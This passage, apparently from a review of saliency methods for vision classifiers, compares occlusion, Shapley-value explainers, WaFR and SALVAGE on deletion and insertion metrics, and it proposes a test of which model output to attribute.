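Covert and colleagues come closest to a controlled comparison of occlusion and Shapley values. They used both methods to score the same 196 patches, with the same classifier and masking. ViT Shapley's deletion score was lower than occlusion's by 0.226 on ImageNette and 0.387 on MURA, which suggests that averaging over many sets of patches helps considerably. But the number of passes differed, and ViT Shapley's trained explainer can also learn where important patches usually are, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of averaging alone.

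An experiment with WaFR gives a hint about the choice of output. At 224 pixels, its map is mainly a regression on the logit, plus a smaller term with a weight of 0.15. For each patch, this term compares the average class probability of masks that show the patch with that of masks that hide it. The team tested a version that didn't use the probability in this term, apparently replacing it with the logit:

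| Effect of taking out the probability | ResNet-50 | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion | 0.012 lower | 0.010 lower |
| Deletion | 0.003 higher | 0.002 higher |
| muFidelity | 0.014 lower | 0.014 lower |

All the changes are for the worse, but they are small, partly because the term itself has a small effect. Leaving it out lowers insertion by 0.028 on ResNet-50 and 0.044 on VGG16, so changing the output removes about 43% of the term's insertion benefit on ResNet-50 and about 23% on VGG16. Deletion and insertion also track the probability, which should favour scores computed from it. The experiment doesn't show how the two outputs would compare if each were used for the whole map.

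SALVAGE provides weaker evidence in the opposite direction. Its patch values pass through a softmax, so they behave more like logits, whereas ViT Shapley's values add up to a probability directly. Naouar and colleagues found that SALVAGE did better than ViT Shapley on three datasets and slightly worse on MURA when both used the same random masks. SALVAGE also minimises a different error, so the scale of the scores may not explain the difference in results.

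None of the three papers tests a trained explainer against PartitionSHAP or WaFR. The ImageNet benchmark runs occlusion on 49 squares rather than the 196 patches of a typical transformer. Its comparison at equal numbers of passes measures only localisation.

A direct test of the different outputs would take a manageable amount of computation. Revealing 196 patches in 100 random orders takes 19,502 passes per image, or about 20 million for 1,000 images, roughly half as many as SALVAGE's training. Every pass returns all the logits, so the same runs would give estimated Shapley values for the logit, the log-odds, the logit difference and the log-probability. Another 196 passes per image would give occlusion scores for all four outputs.
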